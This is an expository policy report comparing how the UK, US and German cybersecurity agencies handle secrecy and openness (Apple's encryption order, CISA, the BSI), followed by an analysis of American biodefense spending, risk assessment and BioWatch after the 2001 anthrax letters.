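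The tribunal agreed to work from "assumed facts" so that it could hold hearings in public without confirming that the notice existed. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, under those assumptions, the notice covered iCloud users worldwide, including those who had never turned on Advanced Data Protection. It did not allow bulk interception. The Trump administration objected on behalf of American users, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand.

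The *Financial Times* reported that in September the Home Office issued a new order aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October because circumstances had changed. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* quotes Apple as saying it was "gravely disappointed" that its British customers still could not have the setting. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

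The government still would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. The freedom-of-information regulator, the ICO, accepted this in February 2026, relying on an exemption for information connected with security bodies (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). On 19 November the tribunal disagreed and confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), described how widely the facts were already known and noted a *Times* report that cited Home Office sources.

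The tribunal usually accepts a minister's judgement about harm to national security unless it is irrational or otherwise legally flawed. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains why the minister lost this time. Her department claimed to have investigated the leaks and found no government source, but gave no details. It also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done damage. Few outsiders get to test a claim of secrecy against evidence, as the tribunal did here.

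The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful or how much of its content to reveal, and the parties expect a trial in the first half of 2027. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reported in November 2026 that Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable in Britain. Apple says it has never built a back door and never will.

### What the centre could say about encryption

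The Home Office would have these powers wherever the NCSC was housed, so the order to Apple is not a drawback of putting the centre inside GCHQ. But the placement matters for the advice that British users get. They lost a protection against hackers as well as the police, and the national authority on cybersecurity is part of an agency that would benefit from the access the order sought.

GCHQ's leaders can discuss encryption in general terms. In a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2016, Hannigan, then director, said he did not want to ban encryption or require back doors. But officials could not discuss the effects of a particular notice without confirming that it existed.

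In October 2024 the centre published security tips for lawyers that recommended Apple's Advanced Data Protection. In March 2025, a few weeks after Apple withdrew the setting, a security engineer named Alec Muffett noticed that the page was gone and that its address now led to advice without the recommendation. The centre may have removed the page because new British users could no longer turn the setting on. It could instead have left the advice up for existing users, or told lawyers what they had lost and what to use instead. Readers could not tell whether the editors were removing outdated advice or avoiding an argument with the Home Office.

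Martin left the centre in 2020. In a public lecture in November 2021, he argued that the law should not limit the spread of end-to-end encryption unless someone found a technical compromise that worked.

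## Cybersecurity in civilian agencies: CISA and Germany's BSI

The secrecy around Dual_EC and the order to Apple may have come from putting network defense and spying in the same agency. Or any government might behave this way when its investigators want access to people's data. Agencies that defend networks without spying on anyone help distinguish these explanations, and the United States and Germany each have one. Neither agency has been fully independent of the security services, and an American official resigned over this lack of independence in 2009.

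### Beckstrom's resignation and the creation of CISA

Rod Beckstrom, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, ran the National Cyber Security Center, a small office in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that coordinated the defence of government networks. (It was unrelated to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.) He resigned in March 2009 after a year. *US Cyber Head Quits Over Threats To Democracy* (Waterman, 2009) quotes his letter to the homeland security secretary, in which he wrote that the NSA "effectively controls DHS cyber efforts" through staff on loan, the technology it supplied, and a plan to move his office to an NSA building.

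Beckstrom thought that spies and people who run networks have very different cultures, and that letting one organisation monitor all the top government networks would threaten democracy. According to eWeek's *After Only 12 Months, Another U.S. Cyber Chief Resigns*, he wanted a "credible civilian government cyber-security" that worked with the NSA but not under its control. EPIC, a privacy group, took the same side in *Cybersecurity Czar Steps Down, Warns of Growing NSA Influence* (2009), having long argued that an agency engaged in extensive spying should not lead the defence of domestic networks.

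Stewart Baker, a former policy chief at Homeland Security, suspected that money and organisation had frustrated Beckstrom as much as the NSA had. Beckstrom's letter supports this suspicion. In it, he blamed his own department and the White House budget office for giving his office only five weeks of funding in a year. The NSA was partly filling a gap left by the civilian department. Greg Garcia, who had led cybersecurity at Homeland Security until the previous December, didn't share Beckstrom's anxiety, but he also wanted the department to stay in charge. The department had a legal duty to work with states and companies, and he thought they would trust it more than a spy agency.

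The department kept the job, and nearly ten years later Congress gave it a stronger organisation for doing it. CISA's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* (2018) records that on 16 November 2018 the president signed a law turning one of the department's directorates into CISA, which is responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from physical and cyber threats. CISA can give orders to civilian federal departments, but it mostly has to persuade companies and state governments.

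### A public list of flaws under attack

CISA publishes binding operational directives, which civilian departments must obey. The directives do not cover national security systems, as CISA's *BOD 22-01* explains. The NSA oversees those. With this directive, which CISA (2021) announced that November, the agency started a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw qualifies if it appears in the standard public list of vulnerabilities, if reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and if users can take a clear step to address it, such as installing an update. Departments usually had two weeks to fix a recent flaw.

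CISA can be open more easily than the officials who run the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, because attackers already know about every flaw on CISA's list. Still, publishing the list lets outsiders measure whether the flaws get fixed. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon study that found organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. That is a poor result, but the intelligence agencies do not collect such a figure for the flaws they disclose.

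In June 2026 CISA replaced the directive but kept the list. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* gives the four questions that now set the deadline:

- Can outsiders reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
- How much control would the attacker gain?

In the worst cases, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must check whether somebody has already broken in. CISA tried the rules on one agency's flaws and found that about 1% needed fixing within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a LinkedIn post by Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list. He welcomed the clear criteria but was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies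 could meet the deadline. He could judge the rules in public because the rules and the reasons for them were public. CISA's annual reports on compliance will go to senior officials, but the directive does not commit CISA to publishing them.

CISA is also the sole sponsor of the standard public catalogue of security flaws, which is run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In April 2025 MITRE's contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. A year later Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work with the catalogue, said funding had "never been an issue", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Even if the problem in 2025 was only paperwork, security staff worldwide depended on one American agency to extend the contract in time.

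### Watching networks in public and in secret

CISA also inherited EINSTEIN, a set of sensors where civilian departments connect to the internet. EINSTEIN 1, from 2004, recorded which computers exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. EINSTEIN 2, from 2008, compared the traffic with signatures (patterns typical of known attacks) and raised an alarm when it found a match. In 2013 the Department of Homeland Security began to introduce EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, in which internet providers block harmful web addresses and email attachments. Civilians ran the system, but it relied partly on secret signatures from the NSA.

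Homeland Security published a privacy impact assessment for each version of EINSTEIN, which set out what the sensors collected, who could see it and what the risks were. One risk was that an alarm could lead analysts to keep part of an email that a member of the public had sent to a government office. In 2009 the Justice Department published its legal opinions on EINSTEIN 2, which relied partly on the notice that federal employees accept when they log in. The privacy assessments were not independent, because Homeland Security was assessing its own programme, but critics could read the published arguments and dispute them.

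Outside auditors could test the sensors too. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that EINSTEIN had signatures for only 29 of 489 known flaws in five common programs, or about 6%. In 2020 the system missed a Russian spying campaign that breached at least nine federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds network software. EINSTEIN was open to outside scrutiny but performed poorly, and any sensor that looks for known patterns will struggle with new attacks, whoever runs it.

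Meanwhile, the NSA was hunting for hackers on American soil without telling the public. In May and July 2012, Justice Department lawyers secretly allowed it to search internet cables in the United States for addresses and signatures linked to intrusions from abroad. The NSA ran these searches under a programme that lets it intercept Americans' cross-border communications without a warrant when its target is a foreigner overseas. Scientific American's *NSA Snooping Includes Hunting for Computer Hackers*, first published by ProPublica and the *New York Times* in 2015, drew this account from documents provided by Edward Snowden.

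The lawyers limited the NSA to cases where it had evidence tying the hackers to a foreign government. The NSA complained that this left a "huge collection gap", since investigators often can't tell who is behind an attack. It wanted to ask the secret surveillance court to drop the requirement, but a former senior official said the government never made the request.

The main risk to Americans was that monitoring a hacker's traffic also copies any files the hacker steals from a company. According to one NSA document, hacker signatures "pull in a lot". In 2010 an NSA lawyer suggested keeping the stolen data out of the agency's main database so that analysts working on other subjects could not search it, but it is unclear whether anyone followed the advice. The FBI used the NSA's equipment to carry out its own court orders. Prosecutors can use information about Americans that the government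 picks up incidentally.

EINSTEIN monitors the government's own networks, where staff have been told about the monitoring, while the NSA was tracking foreign spies who would have changed their methods if they had seen its signatures. But the government could still have published its legal reasoning and kept the signatures secret, as it had done with EINSTEIN. Jonathan Mayer, then a scholar at Stanford Law School, called the NSA's move into law enforcement's territory "a major policy decision" that the public had never discussed. The NSA was in a position to make that move because it already had access to the cables, the power to use that access and a habit of secrecy.

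Congress chose a more open method with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. The law protects companies from lawsuits when they voluntarily share signs of an attack with the government or each other, provided they first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. Homeland Security runs the main portal but passes the data to other agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, so civilian control of the portal reassured privacy groups less than its designers had hoped. Companies can also stop sharing. The department's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators passing through the automated system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022.

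Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the cyber information-sharing law lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. Congress then extended it to 11 December 2026. The House passed a defence bill that would renew it through 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. In October he was still insisting that a long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The statute that authorises EINSTEIN's parent programme also expires on 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding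 Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions*.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, modeling it on the board that investigates air crashes. The review board was part of the Department of Homeland Security, had about fifteen members from government and industry, and could not compel anyone to give evidence.

Its best-known case began in 2023, when hackers linked to China got into email accounts at 22 organisations and read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which show that a user has already signed in. Microsoft had made the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw, its systems also accepted it for business and government accounts. The hackers could therefore forge tokens for those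 mailboxes. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because it had paid for extra activity logs and written its own alert.

The board published its report in April 2024. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found an error in Microsoft's account. In September 2023 the company had said the key probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft later realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key.

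The board's report on Microsoft is as good as the British work on Huawei's software, and in one way more impressive, because Microsoft was a domestic company and the government itself depended on it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The board was less willing to investigate the government. Biden had ordered it to start with the SolarWinds campaign, in which EINSTEIN and several departments had failed, but it studied a flaw in a free software library instead and never did a full review of SolarWinds.

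In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Congress had not established the board by law, so the administration could stop the investigation without a congressional vote.

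### Krebs, election falsehoods and the cuts

Trump had already clashed with CISA in his first term. In 2020 its first director, Christopher Krebs, ran a web page that corrected false rumours about voting. On 12 November, while Trump was claiming that the election had been stolen, CISA and a group of election officials issued a statement calling it the most secure in American history. Trump fired Krebs five days later. EFF's *An Open Letter on Election Security* notes that the White House had also forced out Bryan Ware, CISA's assistant director for cybersecurity, and warns that such pressure could bring partisanship into expert work. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's security clearance and ordered an investigation of him.

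CISA's critics had a more serious complaint, which concerned free speech. During the 2020 election, its staff had forwarded election officials' reports of false posts to social media companies, which decided whether to remove them. CISA had no power to order a removal, but a company may find it hard to ignore a request from a security agency. Jen Easterly, Krebs's successor, said in 2021 that "cognitive infrastructure" was the most critical infrastructure. This was a securitizing move because it extended protection from voting machines to voters' beliefs.

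In October 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in June 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue, so it never decided whether CISA had acted lawfully. CISA had already stopped forwarding posts by then. The dispute is evidence that a civilian agency can endanger civil liberties without intercepting anyone's messages.

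*Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, April 2025) reported that the White House was still angry about this work when it planned to shrink CISA. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, left in the first months of Trump's second term. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* adds that nearly all senior officials had left, that CISA largely stopped helping local election officials, and that some staff reportedly moved to immigration enforcement. The president's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed cutting CISA from 3,732 posts to 2,649.

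The administration later began hiring again while still proposing cuts:

- Its fiscal 2027 budget would remove another $385 million and about 867 posts, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.
- In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said CISA probably needed around 600 more people. By September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances.
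- At a hearing on 19 November, senators heard that CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025.
- Six days later the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, but MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* points out that it did not give the effect on total staffing.

Administration officials say that a smaller CISA can concentrate on defending federal networks and infrastructure. The administration's nominee for director, Michael LoSapio, told senators that more money does not necessarily buy more security. That can be true, but the proposed cuts would also affect the staff who warn states and utilities. Senator Elissa Slotkin reminded him that CISA had found a threat to water systems in July and briefed the states. In August, House Democrats asked the GAO to study the damage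 from staffing cuts. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports their complaint that people knew little about it.

The evidence here supports the claim that civilian agencies are more open, but it is less clear that they are easier to weaken. In April 2025 Trump also fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, and press reports that spring said the NSA planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian posts. The size of the NSA's workforce is secret, so outsiders can't work out what share that was. Some of the apparent difference between CISA and the NSA may therefore come from CISA's openness, which lets journalists count its losses.

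CISA had weaknesses that the NSA did not. Its work drew it into a partisan quarrel, and it produced little that a president personally depends on, whereas the NSA supplies intelligence to the White House every day. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* noted in 2026 that CISA was on its third acting director and had not recently had a Senate-confirmed one.

### Germany's BSI under the interior ministry

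Germany separated the protection of government communications from foreign intelligence long before Obama's Review Group proposed something similar for the NSA. West Germany's government code experts had worked inside the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), the foreign intelligence agency. On 1 January 1991, those who protected government communications moved to a new civilian agency, the BSI, while the codebreakers stayed at the BND. The BSI's first president, Otto Leiberich, also came from the BND.

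The BSI answered to the interior ministry, which also oversees the Federal Criminal Police Office and the domestic intelligence service. The law creating the BSI required it to support the police and domestic intelligence in some circumstances and to keep a record of their requests. The BSI had no spying mission, but its minister was also responsible for police and intelligence officers who wanted to get into computers.

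From about 2007 the federal police were developing software to search suspects' computers secretly over the internet. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court restricted such searches to cases with concrete signs of danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as someone's life, and required a judge's approval. In March 2015 the news site netzpolitik.org published internal documents from this period. It reported that the BSI had helped develop the spyware and had given source code to the police, while publicly denying that it was involved.

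The BSI had a respectable argument for helping with police spyware. In 2011 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, examined spyware that a private company had sold to German police. The program was so badly protected that a stranger could have taken control of it and planted evidence on the suspect's computer. Experts from the BSI might have prevented that. The BSI could have made this argument openly, but it denied helping, and the denial damaged trust in the same way as the NSA's silence about Dual_EC, even though no spy agency was in charge.

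The BSI has also kept defensive findings to itself. In 2010 it commissioned a study of TrueCrypt, a popular free program for encrypting disks, which found several weaknesses. The public saw the study only in 2019, after a freedom-of-information request. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BSI warned against antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Papers released after another request showed that officials had coordinated the warning with the interior ministry, and some experts thought the BSI had started from the result and looked for technical reasons afterwards. A court had already upheld the warning, which was defensible given what Moscow could force a Russian company to do. Still, the BSI presented an at least partly political judgement as a technical one.

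In October 2022 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, removed the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, after a satirical television programme criticised his contacts with an association that had a member linked to Russian intelligence. The ministry later decided against disciplinary proceedings. As with Krebs, a politician could remove the head of a technical agency quickly and without proving misconduct.

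The governing parties had promised in 2021 to make the BSI more independent and to require every state body to report software flaws to it. Supporters thought people would report flaws more readily if the interior ministry could not pass them to the police. The case for keeping ministerial control is that a minister answers to parliament, whereas the head of an independent agency might answer to nobody. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 before enacting either promise.

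The BSI has nevertheless grown, so a civilian agency need not suffer losses like CISA's. In December 2025 a law implementing European rules put it in charge of supervising cybersecurity at about 29,500 companies and other organisations, which must report serious incidents to it. It still answers to the minister responsible for the federal police.

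## American biodefense spending and threat assessment after 2001

Germany's BSI grew gradually over three decades, but American biodefense spending nearly quadrupled in one year after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. The money went to health agencies, the armed forces and the new Department of Homeland Security, which all worked on the same danger at the same time.

In September and October 2001, within weeks of the 11 September attacks, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores from New Jersey to news organisations and two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. A person who inhales enough of these hardy spores will probably die without prompt treatment. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, including two workers at a Washington postal centre that had sorted the sealed envelopes. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for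 two months. By 2008, when the FBI named a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory as the sender, the government had spent or allocated nearly $50 billion on defence against biological weapons.

### What the government spent

That total comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008), one of two series that tracked biodefense spending. It covers eleven departments and agencies and includes protection for soldiers. The other series, from the University of Pittsburgh's biosecurity centre, covers civilian biodefense. Ari Schuler, an analyst there, estimated that seven departments and agencies spent $414 million in fiscal 2001 and about $7.6 billion in fiscal 2005.

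Crystal Franco and others continued the civilian series and revised its figures. A later report in the series, *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013), covered nine departments and agencies. It left out programmes solely for pandemic flu, military programmes with no civilian use, and general disaster programmes that did not mention biodefense.

| Fiscal year | Civilian programmes, Sell and Watson ($ billion) | Civilian and military programmes, Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation ($ billion) |
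|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 24.4 for 2001 to 2005 together | 1.3 |
| 2002 | | 5.0 |
| 2003 | | 5.6 |
| 2004 | | 7.2 |
| 2005 | | 9.5 |
| 2006 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 2007 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 2008 | 5.5 | 6.5 (estimate) |
| 2009 | 8.2 | 9.0 (request) |
| 2010 | 5.7 | |
| 2011 | 5.7 | |
| 2012 | 5.6 | |
| 2013 | 5.9 (estimate) | |
| 2014 | 6.7 (request) | |

The peaks in 2005 and 2009 are mostly due to Congress giving one programme, Project BioShield, several years' money at once. Excluding BioShield, the civilian total for 2009 was $6.0 billion. Budget requests also differ from what agencies later spend. Franco and Sell's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2011-FY2012* put the 2012 budget at $6.42 billion, nearly $900 million more than the later figure for actual spending. Homeland Security could not give the analysts complete data.

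Most of this money also served other purposes. Of the $78.8 billion in the civilian series, $64.9 billion went to programmes with wider goals, such as preparing hospitals for any emergency or studying how bacteria cause disease. The Department of Health and Human Services received about two-thirds of the total. The remaining $13.9 billion went to programmes that dealt only with biological attack. Two security departments, Homeland Security and Defense, together received about 85% of that money, excluding BioShield. BioShield is left out because Homeland Security held its money while the health department did most of the buying.

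Very little of the money went to stopping people from acquiring biological weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* counted $874 million for this between 2001 and 2008, less than 2% of the total. Most of the $874 million paid for work in the former Soviet Union, such as securing dangerous pathogens.

### BioShield, VaxGen and BARDA

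Drug companies had little reason to develop a treatment for smallpox or plague, because the government was the only likely customer. Project BioShield, which became law in July 2004, offered them a guaranteed market of up to $5.6 billion over ten years. Homeland Security determined which agents posed a material threat to the country. The health department then chose products to counter them, and could order a vaccine years before regulators licensed it, though it usually paid only on delivery.

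The first large contract failed. In November 2004 the health department ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million from VaxGen, a small California company that had never brought a vaccine to market. The vaccine proved unstable in storage, regulators stopped a planned trial, and the department cancelled the contract on 19 December 2006. Because the department paid only on delivery, taxpayers avoided most of the cost, but the country had waited two years for a vaccine it never received. Large companies had mostly stayed away from BioShield, and a small one could run out of money long before it had anything to deliver.

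On the day of the cancellation, President Bush signed a law creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) inside the health department. BARDA could pay companies in stages during the expensive years between a promising laboratory result and a finished product, and it could drop failing projects early. Congress later authorised the transfer of BioShield's remaining money from Homeland Security to the health department, which put the budget with the people buying the medicines. The programme still had problems, including the cost of replacing stockpiled products and the use of BioShield money for other purposes (Congressional Research Service, 2014).

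### Laboratories that nobody counted

Scientists study the most dangerous pathogens in laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, which have sealed rooms and filtered air. Level 4 is for diseases such as Ebola. By the Center for Arms Control's count, the government had spent, allocated or requested about $1.9 billion by 2008 to build or improve at least 20 high-containment facilities, seven of them at level 4.

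Each department decided how many laboratories it needed for its own work, but none was responsible for the total. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) called for a national strategy, and the auditors asked the president's national security adviser to name one body to assess the country's needs and risks. The adviser's staff replied that this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". When the auditors asked what criteria the staff had used, the staff did not answer and suggested asking the White House science office.

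The science office told GAO's auditors that a single government-wide evaluation would be too broad and cumbersome, though it supported regular reviews of research needs. It also disputed that the number of laboratories had grown. Nobody had a full count, so GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) counted only those registered to hold the most dangerous pathogens. Their number rose from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010.

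The two sides also disagreed about risk. Small risks add up across laboratories, just as the yearly chance of rediscovering a software flaw adds up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident in a year. The yearly chance of at least one such accident nationwide would then have risen from about 74% in 2008 to about 78% in 2010. The science office could fairly answer that a new laboratory may be safer than the old one it replaces. But the auditors had an example of a failure at a recently built level 4 laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Construction workers had cut a grounding cable outside the building, and nobody noticed until the power failed, though no pathogen escaped. The local building code had not required anyone to monitor the cable, and there was no national standard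 for such buildings.

### The microbiologists' letter

Many scientists thought the government was also distorting research. In March 2005 the journal *Science* published an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 758 microbiologists, organised by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University. They compared grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005:

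- Grants that mentioned the government's priority bioweapon agents rose from 33 to 497.
- Grants for the harmless microbes that biologists use as models fell from 490 to 289.
- Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457.

The signatories called this a "misdirection" of priorities because few Americans caught the diseases that had gained the most funding. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that within weeks, 77 of the NIH's own scientists joined the criticism and the director agreed to meet the organisers.

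NIAID, the NIH's infectious-disease institute, had received most of the new money. Its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) rejected the letter's conclusions. The institute's budget for non-biodefense research had grown from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005. The letter took its figures for basic research on bacteria from four grant-review panels, but 21 panels had handled such applications in 2000 and 30 did so in 2004. The second of the two periods it compared was also eight months shorter than the first.

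The short period explains only part of the fall, because scaling the later counts up to a full five years still leaves decreases of about 32% for model microbes and 16% for other pathogens. The missing panels are a better objection, because four panels can't show what happened across the institute. But NIAID's own tables show that its non-biodefense project grants fell from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, while its biodefense grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID blamed the fall on inflation and a flat budget. *Biodefense spending by the numbers* (Miller, 2005) compared the two sets of data and concluded that they gave no clear picture.

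The institute's most interesting argument was that the administration had already decided to spend the $1.5 billion a year on biodefense research, and Defense or Homeland Security would have received it if the NIH had not. Either department might have done less for university scientists. The institute used the money for research on tuberculosis, influenza and food poisoning as well as anthrax, and its grants for salmonella research rose by 270% in four years. This is a good argument for giving the money to a health agency, but it doesn't address the signatories' complaint that the president had chosen the wrong priority.

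### The bioterrorism risk assessment

President Bush ordered Homeland Security in 2004 to assess biological threats every two years, so that the government could direct its money at the worst ones. The department's first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, finished in 2006, ranked 28 agents. Contractors at the Battelle Memorial Institute built it as an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is one way that an attack could unfold. Terrorists might choose a particular target, then a particular pathogen, then succeed or fail in obtaining it, and so on. Experts on biological weapons gave each step a probability. Computer models of disease estimated the harm, C, at the end of each branch. The risk from one branch was

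p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × C

and the risk from a pathogen was the sum of the branches in which terrorists used it.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated the risk of a bioterrorist attack by multiplying together the probabilities of each step, then multiplying the result by the number of people the attack would kill. If an attack has four steps, each with a one in ten chance of success, its overall probability is one in 10,000, so an attack that would kill 100,000 people has an expected toll of ten. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method. Five members of the review committee objected in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that multiplying so many small numbers makes a terrible attack look trivial. They wrote that before 2001 the same method would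 have led analysts to dismiss an attack on the World Trade Center with airliners.

Multiplication is the correct way to combine probabilities, and adding up all the branches restores the total. The committee's deeper objection is that terrorists can respond to defenses. They may change their weapon when a government stockpiles the antidote, whereas an earthquake doesn't move to another city when one city strengthens its buildings.

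Suppose that terrorists have an 80% chance of using agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 20% chance of using agent B, which would kill 900. The expected toll is 980. A perfect vaccine against A seems to cut this to 180, a reduction of 82%. If the terrorists hear of the vaccine and switch to B, the toll is 900, and the true reduction is 8%. Experts could account for this switch when they set the probabilities, but they would have to set them again for every defence the government might buy.

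The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) said mathematical and statistical mistakes had "corrupted results" in the department's assessment. The council's committee also found that the disease models needed data that did not exist for any agent on the assessment's list, even anthrax, so the results looked far more precise than they were. The committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk. It advised the department not to build later assessments on it or extend it to chemical and nuclear threats. It also recommended models that work out the terrorists' best move instead of asking experts to guess it.

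Homeland Security deserves credit for requesting the review and declassifying parts of a secret document so that the committee could publish its criticism. Few secret assessments get such a test. But the department received the draft for security review in January 2008, and the public did not see the report until late September. Meanwhile the department wrote a rebuttal, DHS (2008), and finished its second assessment. The committee members thought no change in the new version would alter their judgement. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the department thanked the reviewers and promised to adopt the advice that was "credible, substantiated".

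### BioWatch

Homeland Security also runs BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 cities that began work in 2003. Workers collect the samplers' filters and take them to a laboratory, which tests them for the DNA of a few dangerous pathogens. GAO found in 2012 that confirming a pathogen could take 12 to 36 hours. Doctors can treat anthrax much more successfully before symptoms appear, so even a warning that slow might save thousands of lives if it were reliable.

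The Los Angeles Times' *DHS* investigation reported 56 false alarms through 2008, most of which the government had never disclosed. The alarms threatened to disrupt two Super Bowls and a Democratic convention. Officials argued that they weren't false, because the laboratory had found the DNA it was looking for. But the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011) counted them as false positives because there had been no attack. Some of the pathogens, or their close relatives, live naturally in American soil and animals.

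State and local officials never ordered an evacuation or gave out emergency medicine because of a BioWatch alarm. They were right to hesitate, because the system was producing about ten false alarms a year. If the chance of a real attack was one in a hundred each year, and BioWatch was certain to detect it, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine.

BioWatch may also miss real attacks. It is meant to detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but HSToday reports that the rush to install it in 2003 left too little time for testing. Homeland Security later commissioned tests, but according to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), it could not interpret the results because it had never decided how well the system needed to perform. GAO recommended that the department stop pursuing upgrades until it knew what the existing machines could do, and the department broadly agreed.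 It had already abandoned a faster, automated version. Between 2007 and 2013, BioWatch cost about $657 million.

### The smallpox campaign

Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, and the only known stocks of the virus are in one American and one Russian laboratory. In December 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, President Bush announced a vaccination campaign in case an enemy had the virus. The military vaccinated about 450,000 people in under six months, nearly all under orders. The civilian campaign was voluntary and began in January 2003. It aimed to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers first, then up to 10 million emergency workers. Fewer than 40,000 civilians volunteered, about 8% of the first target.

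Health workers had reasons to refuse the smallpox vaccine. It contains a live virus that can harm people with weak immune systems, and doctors soon found that it sometimes inflamed the heart. Congress did not pass a compensation scheme for the injured until April. The greater difficulty was that the benefit depended on how likely an attack was, and the government would not share its evidence. Health workers, unlike soldiers, could refuse to rely on a secret threat assessment, and the CDC, which ran the civilian campaign, had no independent evidence to offer them. American inspectors found no smallpox in Iraq after the invasion. An Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2005 that the government had never properly explained the policy to the people it was asking to take the risk.

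### The Fort Detrick centre and the weapons treaty

Homeland Security's risk assessment came from its own laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, on the Army base at Fort Detrick in Maryland. One half of the centre analyses evidence from biological crimes. The other does threat characterization, which means studying what an attacker could do with a pathogen, partly through experiments. In this work, much of which is secret, scientists might test how long a microbe survives in the air or whether an existing vaccine would protect against a new strain.

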